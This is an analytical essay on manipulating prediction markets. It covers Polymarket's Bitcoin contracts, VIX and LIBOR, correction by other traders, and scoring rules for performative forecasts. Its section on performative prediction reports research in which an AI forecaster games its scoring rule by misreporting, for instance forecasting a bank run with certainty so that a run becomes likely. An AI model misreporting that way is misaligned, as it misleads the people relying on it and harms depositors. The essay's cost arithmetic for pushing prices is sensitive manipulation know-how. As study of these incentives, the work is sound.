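If news had caused the jump in late trading, Bitcoin should have stayed at its new price. But after the five-minute contract launched, about a tenth of the price move in the final ten seconds before each close reversed within the next ten. No such reversal followed these closes before the launch, and the fifteen-minute contract did not produce one.

Late trading was also heaviest when pushing the price had the best chance of deciding the bet. In the roughly 6 percent of periods when the contract still traded between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close, the late surge was about 3.9 times as large as in other periods, and about a quarter of the price move reversed. At 11 closes, the five-minute and fifteen-minute contracts were both near even and settled at the same moment, so one push could win both bets. The surge at those closes was about 48 times as large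 as at closes where only the five-minute contract settled and its outcome was fairly clear, but 11 closes is a very small sample.

To find individual pushes, Dai, Jia and Yu divided the net flow in the last ten seconds by the typical ten-second flow earlier in the same period. They flagged the top tenth of periods (1,613 of 16,073), in which the late flow was at least 16 times the typical level. The flagged periods fell disproportionately at night and on weekends, when fewer people trade and a given order moves the price further.

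In many flagged periods, the late flow went against the side bettors favored. The table compares how often the less likely side then won in flagged and unflagged periods.

| Price of the favored side ten seconds before the close | Less likely side won after a push in its favor | Less likely side won in unflagged periods |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 65% | 41% |
| 60–70 cents | 68% | 29% |
| 70–80 cents | 54% | 18% |
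| 80–90 cents | 54% | 9% |
| 90 cents or more | 34% | 1% |

In the last row, bets that seemed at least 90 percent certain failed a third of the time when a large order went against them.

That row gives a rough estimate of the stake a trader would need to break even on a push. Late flow in the flagged periods averaged $1.7 million. Suppose a trader buys that much Bitcoin and sells it shortly afterward for 0.05 percent less, which costs $850 before fees. If the trader can buy contracts on the less likely side at 10 cents and the push works 34 percent of the time, each contract earns an average of 24 cents in profit. The trader breaks even with about 3,500 contracts, which cost $350. A position of that size is plausible, given the 105,000 contracts traded in a typical period.

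The overturned bets show that large late orders decided outcomes, but not why anyone placed them. The flagged periods probably include a good deal of ordinary trading. When one side already traded at 90 cents or more, 304 of the flagged pushes went against it and 300 went with it. Dai, Jia and Yu take the first group as evidence that manipulators try to overturn near-certain results. But a trader has little reason to spend money on a bet that is almost won, and we would also expect a near-even split if the large orders had nothing to do with the contract.

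### Who made the money

Polymarket records every bet on a public blockchain, so anyone can calculate how much each account, or wallet, won. Dai, Jia and Yu labeled a wallet a manipulator if it traded in at least five flagged periods and made at least $2,000 in them in total. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 met the test. Together they made $8.2 million in the flagged periods, or about $5,100 per period, and roughly broke even in the rest. Market makers lost $0.6 million in the flagged periods, and everyone else lost $7.6 million.

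A serious weakness of the method is that it picks out winners. If 10,000 people each made five fair bets of $1,000 on coin tosses, about 310 of them would win all five and collect about $1.6 million between them. As a group, they would roughly break even on their other bets. A group of lucky traders would therefore look much like the 821 wallets, with large profits in the periods used to choose them and none elsewhere.

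The $7.6 million loss depends on the same labels. Since the winnings come from other traders, removing several hundred big winners from a group makes the rest look as if they lost money.

The blockchain also doesn't show who traded on Binance, so some of the 821 wallets may belong to people who used fast price data to bet on the side that someone else's push on the price was about to make win. Dai, Jia and Yu acknowledge that a wallet could pass their test through luck or unrelated information. The $8.2 million is best read as the winnings of accounts that did well when large late orders arrived. An unknown share of that money came from manipulation.

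#### The hedging explanation

The main innocent explanation is that market makers were hedging. A market maker who has sold many contracts that pay if Bitcoin rises can offset the risk by buying Bitcoin. Those purchases could push the price up at the close even if the market maker did not intend to change the result.

Dai, Jia and Yu give two replies, the first of which concerns the near-certain bets. When a contract trades at 95 cents with ten seconds left, small moves in Bitcoin hardly change its value, so a market maker has almost nothing to hedge. Yet these periods also had large late orders, and a third of those against the favored side overturned the result.

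Their second reply is that the timing does not fit hedging. Market makers built up their exposure steadily over the five minutes, to about 1,350 contracts, so a hedger should have bought gradually, but the net buying on Binance came in one burst at the end.

The first reply is stronger than the second. When Bitcoin's price is at the strike, a binary contract becomes more sensitive to that price as the close approaches, because a small move has less time to reverse. Under a standard approximation, the Bitcoin needed to hedge 1,350 such contracts is worth 0.4 × 1,350 divided by the standard deviation of the remaining price move. If that standard deviation is 0.1 percent with five minutes left, the hedge is about $540,000 at that point and about $3 million with ten seconds left. A careful hedger could therefore buy heavily in the last seconds of a period if the price is still near the strike.

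Hedging may explain some of the surge in the near-even periods, but it can't explain large orders in the near-certain ones. Those orders must be either pushes or ordinary trades. The August 2026 change in the settlement rule helps show how many were ordinary.

### The switch to an average price

The first version of the paper appeared on June 30, 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it two weeks later. On July 30, Polymarket announced that it would stop settling its short-term cryptocurrency contracts on a single price. *Polymarket ajuste la résolution des marchés de crypto-monnaies pour contrer la manipulation* (Carter, 2026) reports that the change covered seven cryptocurrencies. From August 14, the five-minute Bitcoin contract compared the average price over the 60 seconds before the close with the average over the 60 seconds before the start.

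A push that lasts for the final ten seconds moves a 60-second average only a sixth as much as it moves the closing price. To move the average as far, the manipulator can make the push six times as large. If the price moves in proportion to the order, as in the metal example, the loss rises with the square of the order's size, so the larger push would cost 36 times as much. Six pushes of the original size, one every ten seconds, would cost about six times as much if the price fell back after each. A single push that lasted the whole minute would cost even less, but the manipulator would have to hold the price against a minute of trading by people who think it is wrong.

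Dai, Jia and Yu compared the 79 days before the switch with the 79 days starting August 14. They kept the same cutoff for a flagged period and reran their profit test, which gave a new set of 921 wallets.

| | May 20 to August 6 | August 14 to October 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra order flow in the last ten seconds | 30% | 13% |
| Extra price movement in the last ten seconds | 7% | None detected |
| Share of periods flagged | 10.3% | 6.2% |
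| Bets at 90 cents or more that failed after an opposing push | 27% | 2.5% |
| The same in unflagged periods | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Profit of the 921 wallets in flagged periods | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

The drop in profit from $7.4 million to $8,000 is less informative than it looks, because if the 921 wallets had just been lucky, their profits would have vanished in the next period under any settlement rule. A better test would choose the wallets using only the first half of the earlier period and check whether they kept winning in the second half, before the rule changed.

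The failed bets are also an imperfect guide to motives. Averaging reduces the effect of every late order, whether or not the person who placed it cared about the contract. Bettors no longer lose to a ten-second burst of any kind, but they would have gained this protection even if nobody had ever pushed the price on purpose.

The best evidence that traders changed their behavior is how late orders were distributed across periods. Before the switch, the surge in late orders was about 3.3 times as large in near-even periods, when those orders could decide a bet, as in the others. Afterward, there was no detectable difference. Some hedging would also have moved away from the last ten seconds, since five-sixths of the settlement value is fixed by then, and publicity may have deterred some manipulators.

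After the switch, when traders had mostly lost their reason to push the price, bursts large enough to be flagged still occurred in 6.2 percent of periods. If those bursts were ordinary trades, and ordinary trading had not changed, then about 60 percent of the periods flagged before the switch contained only ordinary trades. Manipulation still seems the most likely cause of much of the rest, but the paper's dollar figures probably overstate how much manipulators earned.

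Manipulators could have adapted by pushing earlier in the final minute. Dai, Jia and Yu found a little more trading then, but it was not concentrated in near-even periods, and no more money than usual moved between traders in the periods with the largest net flow over the whole minute.

Short-term contracts on prices have spread beyond cryptocurrencies. In October 2026, Polymarket launched fifteen-minute contracts on gold and silver (Bulusu (2026), in *Polymarket launches 15-minute gold, silver contracts via Chainlink data feed*). Some exchanges already use settlement rules that reduce the effect of a late push on the price. Hourly contracts at CME, a large US futures exchange, settle on an average over the last 30 or 60 seconds. Nasdaq's binary options on its main stock index settle on the closing auction, which combines a whole day's closing orders into one price.

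### The dispute over the VIX

A similar dispute over hedging remains unresolved for the VIX, an index of how much traders expect US stocks to move. Cboe, the exchange that runs the index, calculates it from the prices of options on the S&P 500. VIX contracts settle on a value calculated from an auction of those options. Some of the options in the formula seldom trade, so a modest order can move their prices and change the payout on a much larger number of VIX contracts.

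Griffin and Shams (2018), in *Manipulation in the VIX?*, found that trading in S&P 500 options jumped at settlement, but only in the options used to calculate the VIX settlement price. The jump was larger for options with more influence on that price. They also looked at a similar European contract with a different settlement procedure, and concluded that neither hedging nor coordinated trading without intent to manipulate fit the evidence.

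Cboe's chairman and president answered the manipulation claims in an open letter in April 2018, according to CAIA's *The CBOE and VIX* (2018). BloombergQuint's *Is the VIX Being Gamed?* reports the exchange's explanation that traders were replacing their expiring VIX futures with options. A trader who wants to stay exposed to volatility after a future expires can buy the options that make up the index, and buying them at the settlement auction most closely matches the price at which the future pays out.

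A trader replacing futures would buy exactly the options in the formula, and more of those with more weight, so volume figures alone aren't enough to tell replacement from manipulation. A record of each trader's positions could be used to tell them apart. A trader who is replacing futures ends up with about the same exposure as before, while a manipulator trades to raise the payout on a larger position and then wants to get rid of the options. The Bitcoin study had every wallet's bets but not the matching spot trades, so it faced part of the same problem, though it had the advantage of a change in the settlement rule.

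### When averaging is not enough

An average can be vulnerable if the manipulator can influence how it weights each price. *High Frequency Manipulation at Futures Expiry* (Agarwalla, Jacob and Varma, 2014) examines a case of alleged manipulation of settlement prices for single-stock futures, which the Indian securities regulator identified in 2013. Those prices were volume-weighted averages over the last half hour of trading. A trader can raise such an average by trading heavily at a high price, even if the price is high only briefly. Polymarket's average gives every second the same weight, so extra volume helps a manipulator only if it keeps the price up for longer.

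An average of opinions has a different weakness, which is that contributors can move it without trading. LIBOR, an interest rate that once determined payments on trillions of dollars of loans and derivatives, was such an average. Every day, a panel of banks estimated their cost of borrowing from one another. The administrator dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest. In June 2012, US and British authorities fined Barclays about $450 million after finding that its traders had asked colleagues to submit rates that would help their positions.

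With a panel of 16 banks, LIBOR is the average of eight estimates, so one bank can move it by at most an eighth of the change in its own estimate. If a bank raises its estimate by 0.008 percentage points, LIBOR rises by at most 0.001 points, which is worth $25,000 on $10 billion of three-month contracts. The bank doesn't have to make a losing trade to move LIBOR, so the cost of moving the record is almost entirely the risk of punishment.

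That risk depends partly on whether anyone can prove the record false. A heated sensor gives a reading that doesn't match those of other instruments, but a bank estimating its own borrowing cost may have several honest answers to choose from. In 2025, Britain's Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, a trader jailed over LIBOR, because the trial judge had not properly left it to the jury to decide whether the submissions were genuine estimates.

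## Checking whether other traders cancel the manipulation

The cost calculations so far leave out any attempt by other traders to counter the manipulation. But every contract has someone on the other side who loses if a manipulation works, and many researchers expect those people to undo it. Their evidence is mostly about price manipulation, which doesn't change the event itself. For example, a campaign might manipulate the price to make its candidate look stronger.

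### Why a false price attracts correction

Suppose the contract on a late product launch is worth 62 cents and someone buys until it trades at 75. Anyone who still thinks the probability is 62 percent expects to earn 13 cents on each contract they sell at 75, and their selling pushes the price back down.

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, argue that manipulators can make prices more accurate. The manipulator in their model wants to bring the price close to a private target and will give up some profit to do so. Other traders don't know the target, but they know its average and how much it varies. If they expect a push of 5 points, they discount the price by 5 points, so the average target has no effect and only the unexpected part of the push moves the price. If the push is equally likely to be 0 or 10 points, the price ends up 5 points too low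 or too high.

Those surprises also make research more profitable. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes manipulators as noise traders, people whose trades carry no information about the event. In the standard model that Hanson and Oprea adapted, doubling the typical size of the noise doubles what an informed trader expects to earn. Suppose research costs $30 and would earn $20 in a market without a manipulator, so nobody does it. If a manipulator doubles the noise, the research earns $40, and the price comes to reflect what the researcher learned. The manipulator's losses help pay for k in the break-even condition.

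This result holds only on average. A manipulator who wants a high price more than other traders guessed will still mislead them on that occasion. The result also requires traders who can find out the truth and afford to bet on it.

Laboratory evidence on whether other traders cancel manipulation is mixed. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) found that manipulators could not make market prices less accurate as forecasts. But *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) found that well-funded manipulators who cared only about the price could destroy its value as a forecast.

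### How long false prices last

*Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) looked for manipulation in three real betting markets. On October 15, 2004, a single investor's sales on TradeSports, an online exchange, drove the contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 points within minutes. The effect was statistically undetectable three minutes after the attack ended. The effect of an attack a month earlier took about 45 minutes to fade.

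The October trader would have lost more than 10 percent of the investment by buying the contracts back at once. But if the trader wanted publicity, the quick recovery of the price hardly mattered. The attack got wide newspaper coverage for about $20,000, while a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* would have cost $200,000.

Rhode and Strumpf also studied New York's election betting between 1880 and 1944, when party operatives openly placed large bets and newspapers sometimes accused them of rigging the odds. In presidential races, the Democrat's price rose about 12 points around an alleged Democratic attack and fell back sharply on the second day. When they added state and city races, the price was still above its earlier range five days later. There were only 19 such alleged attacks, and some may have been honest reactions to news.

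In their third test, an experiment in 2000, one of them placed 11 bets on the Iowa Electronic Markets, worth $3,116 in total, or about 2 percent of all trading in the presidential contracts. A digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index determined which party to back, so the bets contained no information. On average, the price rose about 4 percent in the first half hour. Half of that rise disappeared within two hours and the rest within twelve.

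The Iowa market had two contracts on the same election, one on which candidate would get the most votes and one on vote shares. Bets on only one contract barely moved the price of the other, which suggests that traders did not think anyone had new information. When the bets were placed on both contracts, the effect lasted about a day. Someone with real news would probably have traded both, so traders found these bets more convincing.

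In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran a much larger experiment on Manifold, a platform where users bet a play currency they could convert into charitable donations. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In one group they bought "yes" until the price rose 5 points, in another they bought "no" until it fell 5 points, and they left the third alone. They compared average prices in the first two groups.

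| Time since the bets | Gap between "yes" and "no" groups | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

More than half of the push remained after two months. Rasooly and Rozzi offer two reasons. Risk-averse traders bet only part of their money against a price they think is wrong, so they don't push it all the way back. In a simulation, 11 traders with widely spread beliefs undid only about 40 percent of a 5-point push. Traders may also treat the new price as evidence. When everyone in the simulation adopted the market price as their own belief, nobody corrected it.

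Traders undid the push faster in busier markets. They reversed about half of it within a week in markets with above-median trading in the previous day, compared with about a fifth in the others. They reversed 47 percent in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, compared with 23 percent elsewhere, although that difference was not significant at the 5 percent level. An outside forecast presumably gives traders information besides the price.

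Manifold's markets were small, averaging 27 traders each, and Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any where moving the price would have cost more than about $2. They repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, this time moving prices by 4 points. The effect again shrank but was still visible on all six days with complete data.

The two field experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Iowa's presidential market had about a thousand active investors, who could check its prices against a second contract, and the experiment there made only 11 bets, too few to detect a small lasting effect. Rasooly and Rozzi also think a modest push may last longer than a huge one because the new price looks plausible. A false price probably lasts for minutes or hours in a busy market, but a believable one can last for months in a quiet market. Even deep markets may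 not be safe from very rich traders. In the simulations in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, the distortion grows with the manipulator's share of the market's capital and lasts longer when others follow the price.

A price that recovers from manipulation can still be less useful to the principal. In the experiments in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers who suspected manipulation relied too little on the price and chose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating it.

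### Why a changed outcome is different

None of this stops a trader from changing the event itself. Suppose the employee in the launch example buys until the price reaches 75 cents and then holds up the component, which raises the chance of delay to 95 percent. Another trader, who believes the contract is worth 62 cents, sells at 75 and expects to earn 13 cents. That trader instead loses an average of 20 cents, because the employee's action has made the price too low.

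In Hanson and Oprea's account, price manipulators subsidize research by losing money to traders who have done it. An outcome manipulator takes money from those traders instead. When they try to correct the price, they sell the manipulator cheap contracts, which makes research less profitable.

If other traders suspect the employee, they will buy too. Their buying moves the price toward 95 cents and reduces the profit on further contracts, but it doesn't release the component. Correction can also come too late. Pushes on Bitcoin's price partly reversed, but only after Polymarket's five-minute contracts had settled. To cancel outcome manipulation, somebody has to act on the event or its record before the contract pays.

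### When both sides push the event

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, optimists help the project they have bet on and pessimists hinder it. Effort adds to or subtracts from the logarithm of the odds of success. A trader's best effort satisfies a condition that reduces to

marginal cost of effort = (own belief − price) / risk aversion.

The belief and the price in this formula already account for every trader's efforts to influence the outcome. A trader whose belief is further from the price holds a larger position and so has more reason to influence the outcome. A more risk-averse trader holds a smaller position and does less to influence it.

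Suppose an optimist gives the project a 50 percent chance, a pessimist gives it 5.9 percent, and the price is 20 cents. Both have a risk aversion of 0.01 per dollar, so each would pay about 50 cents to avoid a coin toss for $10. A push of size m costs 50m² dollars, so its marginal cost is 100m. The optimist chooses a push of 0.30 and the pessimist chooses one of −0.141. The table compares this case with two others.

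| Optimist's belief | Pessimist's belief | Price | Optimist's push | Pessimist's push | Net push | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | $0.50 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0 | $9.00 |
| 50% | 5.9% | $0.20 | 0.30 | −0.141 | 0.159 | $5.50 |
| 94.1% | 50% | $0.80 | 0.141 | −0.30 | −0.159 | $5.50 |

In all three cases, each trader holds about 139 contracts, on opposite sides. Equal and opposite bets don't guarantee equal and opposite efforts. At a price of 20 cents, the same push changes the optimist's estimate 4.5 times as much as the pessimist's, because the optimist's is nearer 50 percent. The pessimist would lose far more than the optimist on a losing bet, so the pessimist values each point of probability about twice as much, but this offsets only part of the difference.

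The net push raises the price from 17.6 to 20 cents. In the last row, the same mechanism lowers it from 82.4 to 80 cents, so a market on a project that is going well makes success slightly less likely. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that, in general, the combined efforts of two equally risk-averse traders raise the chance of an event priced below 50 cents and lower the chance of one priced above it.

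The traders waste most of the money they spend on these efforts. In the first row, they spend $9 and change nothing. In the second, they spend $5.50 on a shift that one person could have produced for $1.26.

#### What the result depends on

The traders in this model take the price as given, as if their own orders were too small to move it. Ottaviani and Sørensen call the assumption "perhaps unrealistic" and adopt it to separate outcome manipulation from price manipulation. The assumption is especially hard to justify with only two traders, since a large purchase by one would raise the price and limit that trader's stake.

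The model also sets the same cost for helping and hindering. Sabotage is often cheaper, because one missing component can hold up a launch that needs fifty people to succeed. If hindering cost half as much, the pessimist in the first row would push by −0.60 instead of −0.30, and the traders' efforts would have cut the project's market price from 57 cents to 50.

The imbalance at prices away from 50 cents comes partly from assuming that effort multiplies the odds. If a given effort instead changed the probability by a fixed number of percentage points, two risk-neutral traders with equal costs and opposite positions would cancel exactly at any price. Ottaviani and Sørensen present their model as one of many possible versions and did not test it on data. It is better evidence that opposing traders can waste effort without fully cancelling each other than that they must push an event's probability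 toward 50%.

### When the traders can share the profit

Those traders oppose each other because one side's winnings come from the other side. In a market run on a shared scoring rule, the principal pays for improvements in the forecast, so two people who control an outcome may earn more by cooperating.

In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das model two agents, Alice and Bob, who can trade in turn before they vote on the outcome. If Bob doesn't trade, he votes according to his private information, as he would have without the market.

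The model has two kinds of equilibrium, depending on how likely Bob is to trade. If he is very unlikely to trade, Alice sets the price at her honest estimate of the average vote, which is what the contract pays. Suppose again that she sees a 75 percent chance that Bob's information favors yes. Her own yes vote contributes 50 cents and his vote contributes an expected 37.5 cents, so if he were certain not to trade, she would set the price at 87.5 cents. If her information helps predict his, an observer can infer what she knew from this price.

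If Bob is likely enough to trade, he and Alice collude in equilibrium. Under a quadratic rule, Alice stops at 75 cents and Bob goes along with her. Even a small chance that Bob will trade changes Alice's choice, as her possible profits on a $100 scale show.

| What Bob does | Alice's profit at 75 cents | Alice's profit at 87.5 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't trade, votes yes | $18.75 | $23.44 |
| Doesn't trade, votes no | −$6.25 | −$14.06 |
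| Average if he doesn't trade | $12.50 | $14.06 |
| Trades | $18.75 | −$14.06 |

The honest price earns Alice $1.56 more on average if Bob stays out. If he trades, it costs her $32.81, because he votes against her. So she colludes if the chance that he will trade is at least about 5 percent. With a logarithmic rule, the threshold is about 4 percent when Alice is 82 percent sure of Bob's information and about 17 percent when she is 52 percent sure.

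When Alice and Bob collude, they take $25 from the principal, and Alice gets three-quarters of it. The final price is exactly right because Bob knows how both of them will vote. A principal who judged this market by its accuracy would rate it perfect, even though the price reflects their plan rather than what they knew beforehand.

#### People who don't trade

The chance that Bob will stay out of the market must be very high to protect the forecast. When a company lets half of a small team bet on the team's own project, the chance that a given teammate stays out is far too low. Keeping most of the people who control an outcome out of the market would also limit how much the rest can change that outcome. For example, if eight others vote honestly alongside Alice and Bob, the two control only 20 percent of the average.

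Chakraborty and Das only sketch this extension. With enough honest voters, Bob can no longer be certain of the result, so he moves the price to his best estimate rather than to zero or a dollar. He can still collude with Alice, but whether he does depends on his private information, so his choice reveals it.

Adding traders who have no influence over the outcome does much less. If they all trade after Bob, Alice and Bob behave exactly as before, because later trades don't affect what they earn.

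### When opponents protect an outcome

People who would lose from a manipulation can deter it if they can also act on the outcome. Suppose a colleague of the employee in the launch example holds 1,000 contracts that pay if the launch is on time. Holding up the component would cost the colleague $250 on average. If the colleague would notice and could get the component released for $100, they would do so. The employee therefore has no reason to spend $150 on holding it up, and neither of them spends anything.

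This works because the other trader can see the act and reverse it. If each could act only in secret, both might spend money trying to change the outcome, as in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, and the principal would have two employees working against each other. An opponent also can't undo the manipulation if the manipulator acts last, as Brian Armstrong did on Coinbase's earnings call.

The losing side may also consist of many people who each have little at stake. Suppose a fixer holds 10,000 contracts and 1,000 people hold 10 each on the other side. A 20-point change in the probability is worth $2,000 to the fixer and costs each of the others $2. If undoing it takes one person $50 of effort, nobody will bother. Many people could undo it together if each had to do almost nothing, but bribing a referee back or guarding a sensor can't be divided into such small efforts.

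A large opponent can bid for control of the outcome, as the hedge fund Solus did when it offered Hovnanian a loan, though its bid failed. Such bidding raises the price of fixing the outcome, but it can also reward the person who controls the outcome for being willing to sell it.

An assessor should reduce q', the probability after intervention, only for opponents who would notice the act in time, could reverse it, and have enough at stake to make reversing it worthwhile. The number of traders on the other side is weak evidence of any of these conditions.

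## Measuring what the agent can influence, including through its own forecast

An agent can change an outcome by bribing someone to fix a match or going to an airport to heat a sensor. If it has a large audience, it may also be able to change an event just by publishing a forecast. A newspaper that predicts a run on a bank can frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, and a forecast of heavy traffic can send drivers another way. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the term performative prediction for forecasts that influence or cause the outcome instead of passively describing it.

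The cost c of this kind of intervention is close to zero, because the principal has already asked for the forecast. The expected penalty is usually small too, because an exaggerated forecast looks much like an honest mistake. The main thing left to measure is how much the forecast changes the event's probability.

### When the honest forecast scores worst

Suppose investors follow a well-known analyst's forecasts of whether start-ups will find funding, so that when the analyst reports a probability r, the true probability becomes 0.2 + 0.6r. A start-up then has a 20 percent chance of finding funding if the analyst reports zero, and an 80 percent chance if the analyst reports 100 percent. The only report that matches the resulting probability is 50 percent, because r = 0.2 + 0.6r only when r is 0.5.

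With S at $100, the analyst's expected Brier deduction splits into a charge for error and a charge for uncertainty as follows.

| Report | Resulting probability | Deduction for error | Deduction for uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | $4 | $16 | $20 |
| 25% | 35% | $1 | $22.75 | $23.75 |
| 50% | 50% | $0 | $25 | $25 |
| 75% | 65% | $1 | $22.75 | $23.75 |
| 100% | 80% | $4 | $16 | $20 |

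The honest report scores worst. An analyst who claims certainty loses $4 for being wrong by 20 points but saves $9 because the event has become easier to predict.

Reports of 0 and 100 percent earn the same score, although the start-up's chances differ by 60 percentage points between them. A tiny side bet would therefore determine which one the analyst reports. The expected value of ten contracts on the start-up is $6 higher if the analyst reports 100 percent instead of 0.

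*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) describes a bank whose depositors read an AI system's forecast of a run. Under the paper's formula for how depositors react, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each be accurate if published. With the Brier score, honest forecasts of 10 and 90 percent each cost the system $9, but a forecast of 100 percent costs only $5.40 and makes a run about 95 percent likely. A system optimizing only its score would therefore forecast a run with certainty, even though it could have honestly forecast 10 percent.

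Sometimes no forecast can come true. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that orders social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 50 percent. If distancing always prevents a large number of cases, and a large number always occurs without it, then a forecast above 50 percent leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many.

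The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public predictions can defeat themselves. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a public forecast can influence events and still be correct. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a learning algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently if it is allowed to choose them partly at random.

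Perdomo also shows why a good track record doesn't show that a forecaster lacks influence. In his example, the event's probability is always one point closer to 50 percent than the forecast, or just on the other side of 50 percent. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50 percent and slightly above it is almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as the forecasts say. That forecaster loses about $25 on a $100 scale, while one who always reports 0 or 100 percent loses $1. An auditor who looked only at the calibrated forecasts and the results would think the forecaster had no effect on the events.

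To measure influence, someone has to vary the forecast. Suppose the analyst's firm took similar start-ups and published a forecast of 40 percent for some and 60 percent for the others, assigned at random. Then 44 percent of the first group and 56 percent of the second would find funding. A 20-point difference in the forecast would change the result by 12 points, and 12 divided by 20 is the 0.6 in the formula.

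### What a different scoring rule can fix

A forecaster has an incentive to misreport even when its influence is weak. A small exaggeration costs the forecaster an amount proportional to the square of the exaggeration, but the benefit from making the event more predictable is proportional to the exaggeration itself, so the benefit is larger when the exaggeration is small enough.

Let s be the number of points by which the event's probability moves when the forecast moves by one point. If q(r) is the probability after a report of r, and G is the convex curve of honest expected scores, a best report strictly between 0 and 100 percent satisfies

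r − q(r) = s × G′(r) / G″(r),

where G′ is the slope of the curve and G″ its curvature. For the Brier score, the right side is s × (r − ½). Suppose s is 0.2 and the honest forecast is 70 percent. The forecaster does best to report about 77 percent, which makes the true probability about 71 percent. The exaggeration saves only 27 cents on a $100 scale, so a modest concern for reputation might prevent it. If influence is linear and s is above one half, as in the start-up example, the best report under the Brier score is always 0 or 100 percent.

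Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule removes the problem in general. For every such rule and every honest forecast strictly between 0 and 100 percent, a false report scores better under some pattern of influence. They also show that this is the normal case. If the pattern of influence is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that a best-scoring report strictly between 0 and 100 percent is also honest is zero.

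With two possible outcomes, a principal who knows an upper limit on s can at least make the error as small as desired by choosing a curve that bends very sharply compared with its slope, such as an exponential. If s is at most 0.6 and the principal will accept an error of one percentage point, the curve e^(60r) is enough. But a small misreport then reduces the agent's expected payment about 22,000 times as much when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule this accurate has stakes that vary exponentially. They consider it unrealistic to pay a human expert millions of dollars near one probability and a few cents near another, and they expect an AI model trained this way to predict poorly where the stakes are low.

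Even that remedy fails when there are three or more outcomes, as in a forecast of which of three candidates will win an election rather than whether one candidate will win. For any given limit on the forecaster's influence, there is a minimum that no proper rule can guarantee an error below. When influence is small, this minimum grows at least in proportion to it.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts of five outcomes under the quadratic rule, drawing the pattern of influence at random. Across 948 usable runs, the best-scoring report differed from the resulting probabilities by an average of 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors. These are toy cases with linear influence, but they suggest that the errors could matter in practice.

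Changing how the forecaster learns can do more than changing the rule. Suppose the analyst's software sets each forecast to match the last result, without accounting for how the forecast will change the result. A forecast of 90 percent leads to a 74 percent success rate, so the software next reports 74. That leads to a rate of 64, and the forecasts gradually settle at the honest 50. In the bank example, the same procedure settles at 10 percent if it starts at 50, but at 90 percent if it starts at 70. Both final forecasts are honest, but in one case the bank very probably suffers a run.

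#### Removing the charge for uncertainty

Boeken and colleagues propose charging the forecaster only for the squared error and not for uncertainty. In the start-up example, the honest report would then cost the forecaster nothing, while a claim of certainty would cost $4.

The principal doesn't know the true probability and has to estimate it from results. If the analyst forecasts 50 percent for each of 20 similar start-ups and 12 find funding, the raw squared error is (0.6 − 0.5)², or 0.01. Chance alone would produce some error, so the principal subtracts an estimate of it, 0.6 × 0.4 / 19, or about 0.013. The result is slightly negative, so the analyst gets a credit of about 26 cents on a $100 scale. Individual scores are noisy, but on average they equal the true squared error. The method needs at least two results under the same forecast, so it can't score a one-time event. It also leaves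 the forecaster indifferent between the bank's honest forecasts of 10 percent and 90 percent.

#### Flat pay and an audit

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, suggests replacing the score with a fixed fee and an audit. The forecaster pays a penalty if the audit finds a misreport, and the chance of failing the audit rises with the gap between the report and the event's probability before the forecast. Since the fee doesn't depend on whether the event happens, the forecaster can only lose by misreporting.

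Adding an audit to a proper score reduces the exaggeration but never eliminates it. In the case where a forecaster reports 77 percent instead of 70, suppose failing an audit costs $1,000 and the chance of failing equals the square of the misreport. Chan's formula then gives a best report of about 70.4 percent.

The flat fee gives the forecaster no reason to do research. The audit requires someone to work out what the forecaster should have said, and Chan concedes that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as the true one. He adds that it is unclear how to impose an audit penalty on an algorithm.

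Another problem is that Chan defines honesty as reporting the probability that held before anyone saw the forecast. In one of his models, confident forecasts make an event less certain, as when supporters of the expected winner stay home. If a candidate has a 90 percent chance of winning and the forecaster reports it, the chance drops to about 64 percent. The flat fee with an audit would reward the 90 percent report, even though it is 26 points too high once people have seen it.

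### Advice that steers a decision

A forecaster can avoid many of these problems by making a separate forecast for each possible response. In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster can say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it. Both statements stay true whatever the government does. But the government will use them to choose a response, and the forecaster can then gain by influencing that choice.

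In the example of the company choosing between two marketing campaigns, suppose radio has a 50 percent chance of success and billboards a 10 percent chance. The forecaster expects to be $16 better off if the company picks billboards, so it reports 5 percent for radio and an honest 10 percent for billboards. The company runs the billboard campaign, so nobody tests the false forecast about radio.

Othman and Sandholm (2010) were the first to analyze this problem formally. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats the possible outcomes alike) gives good incentives when the principal simply takes the action with the highest reported chance of success. They also found that in decision markets, where several traders forecast through an automated market maker, there is always a trader who can gain by exaggerating.

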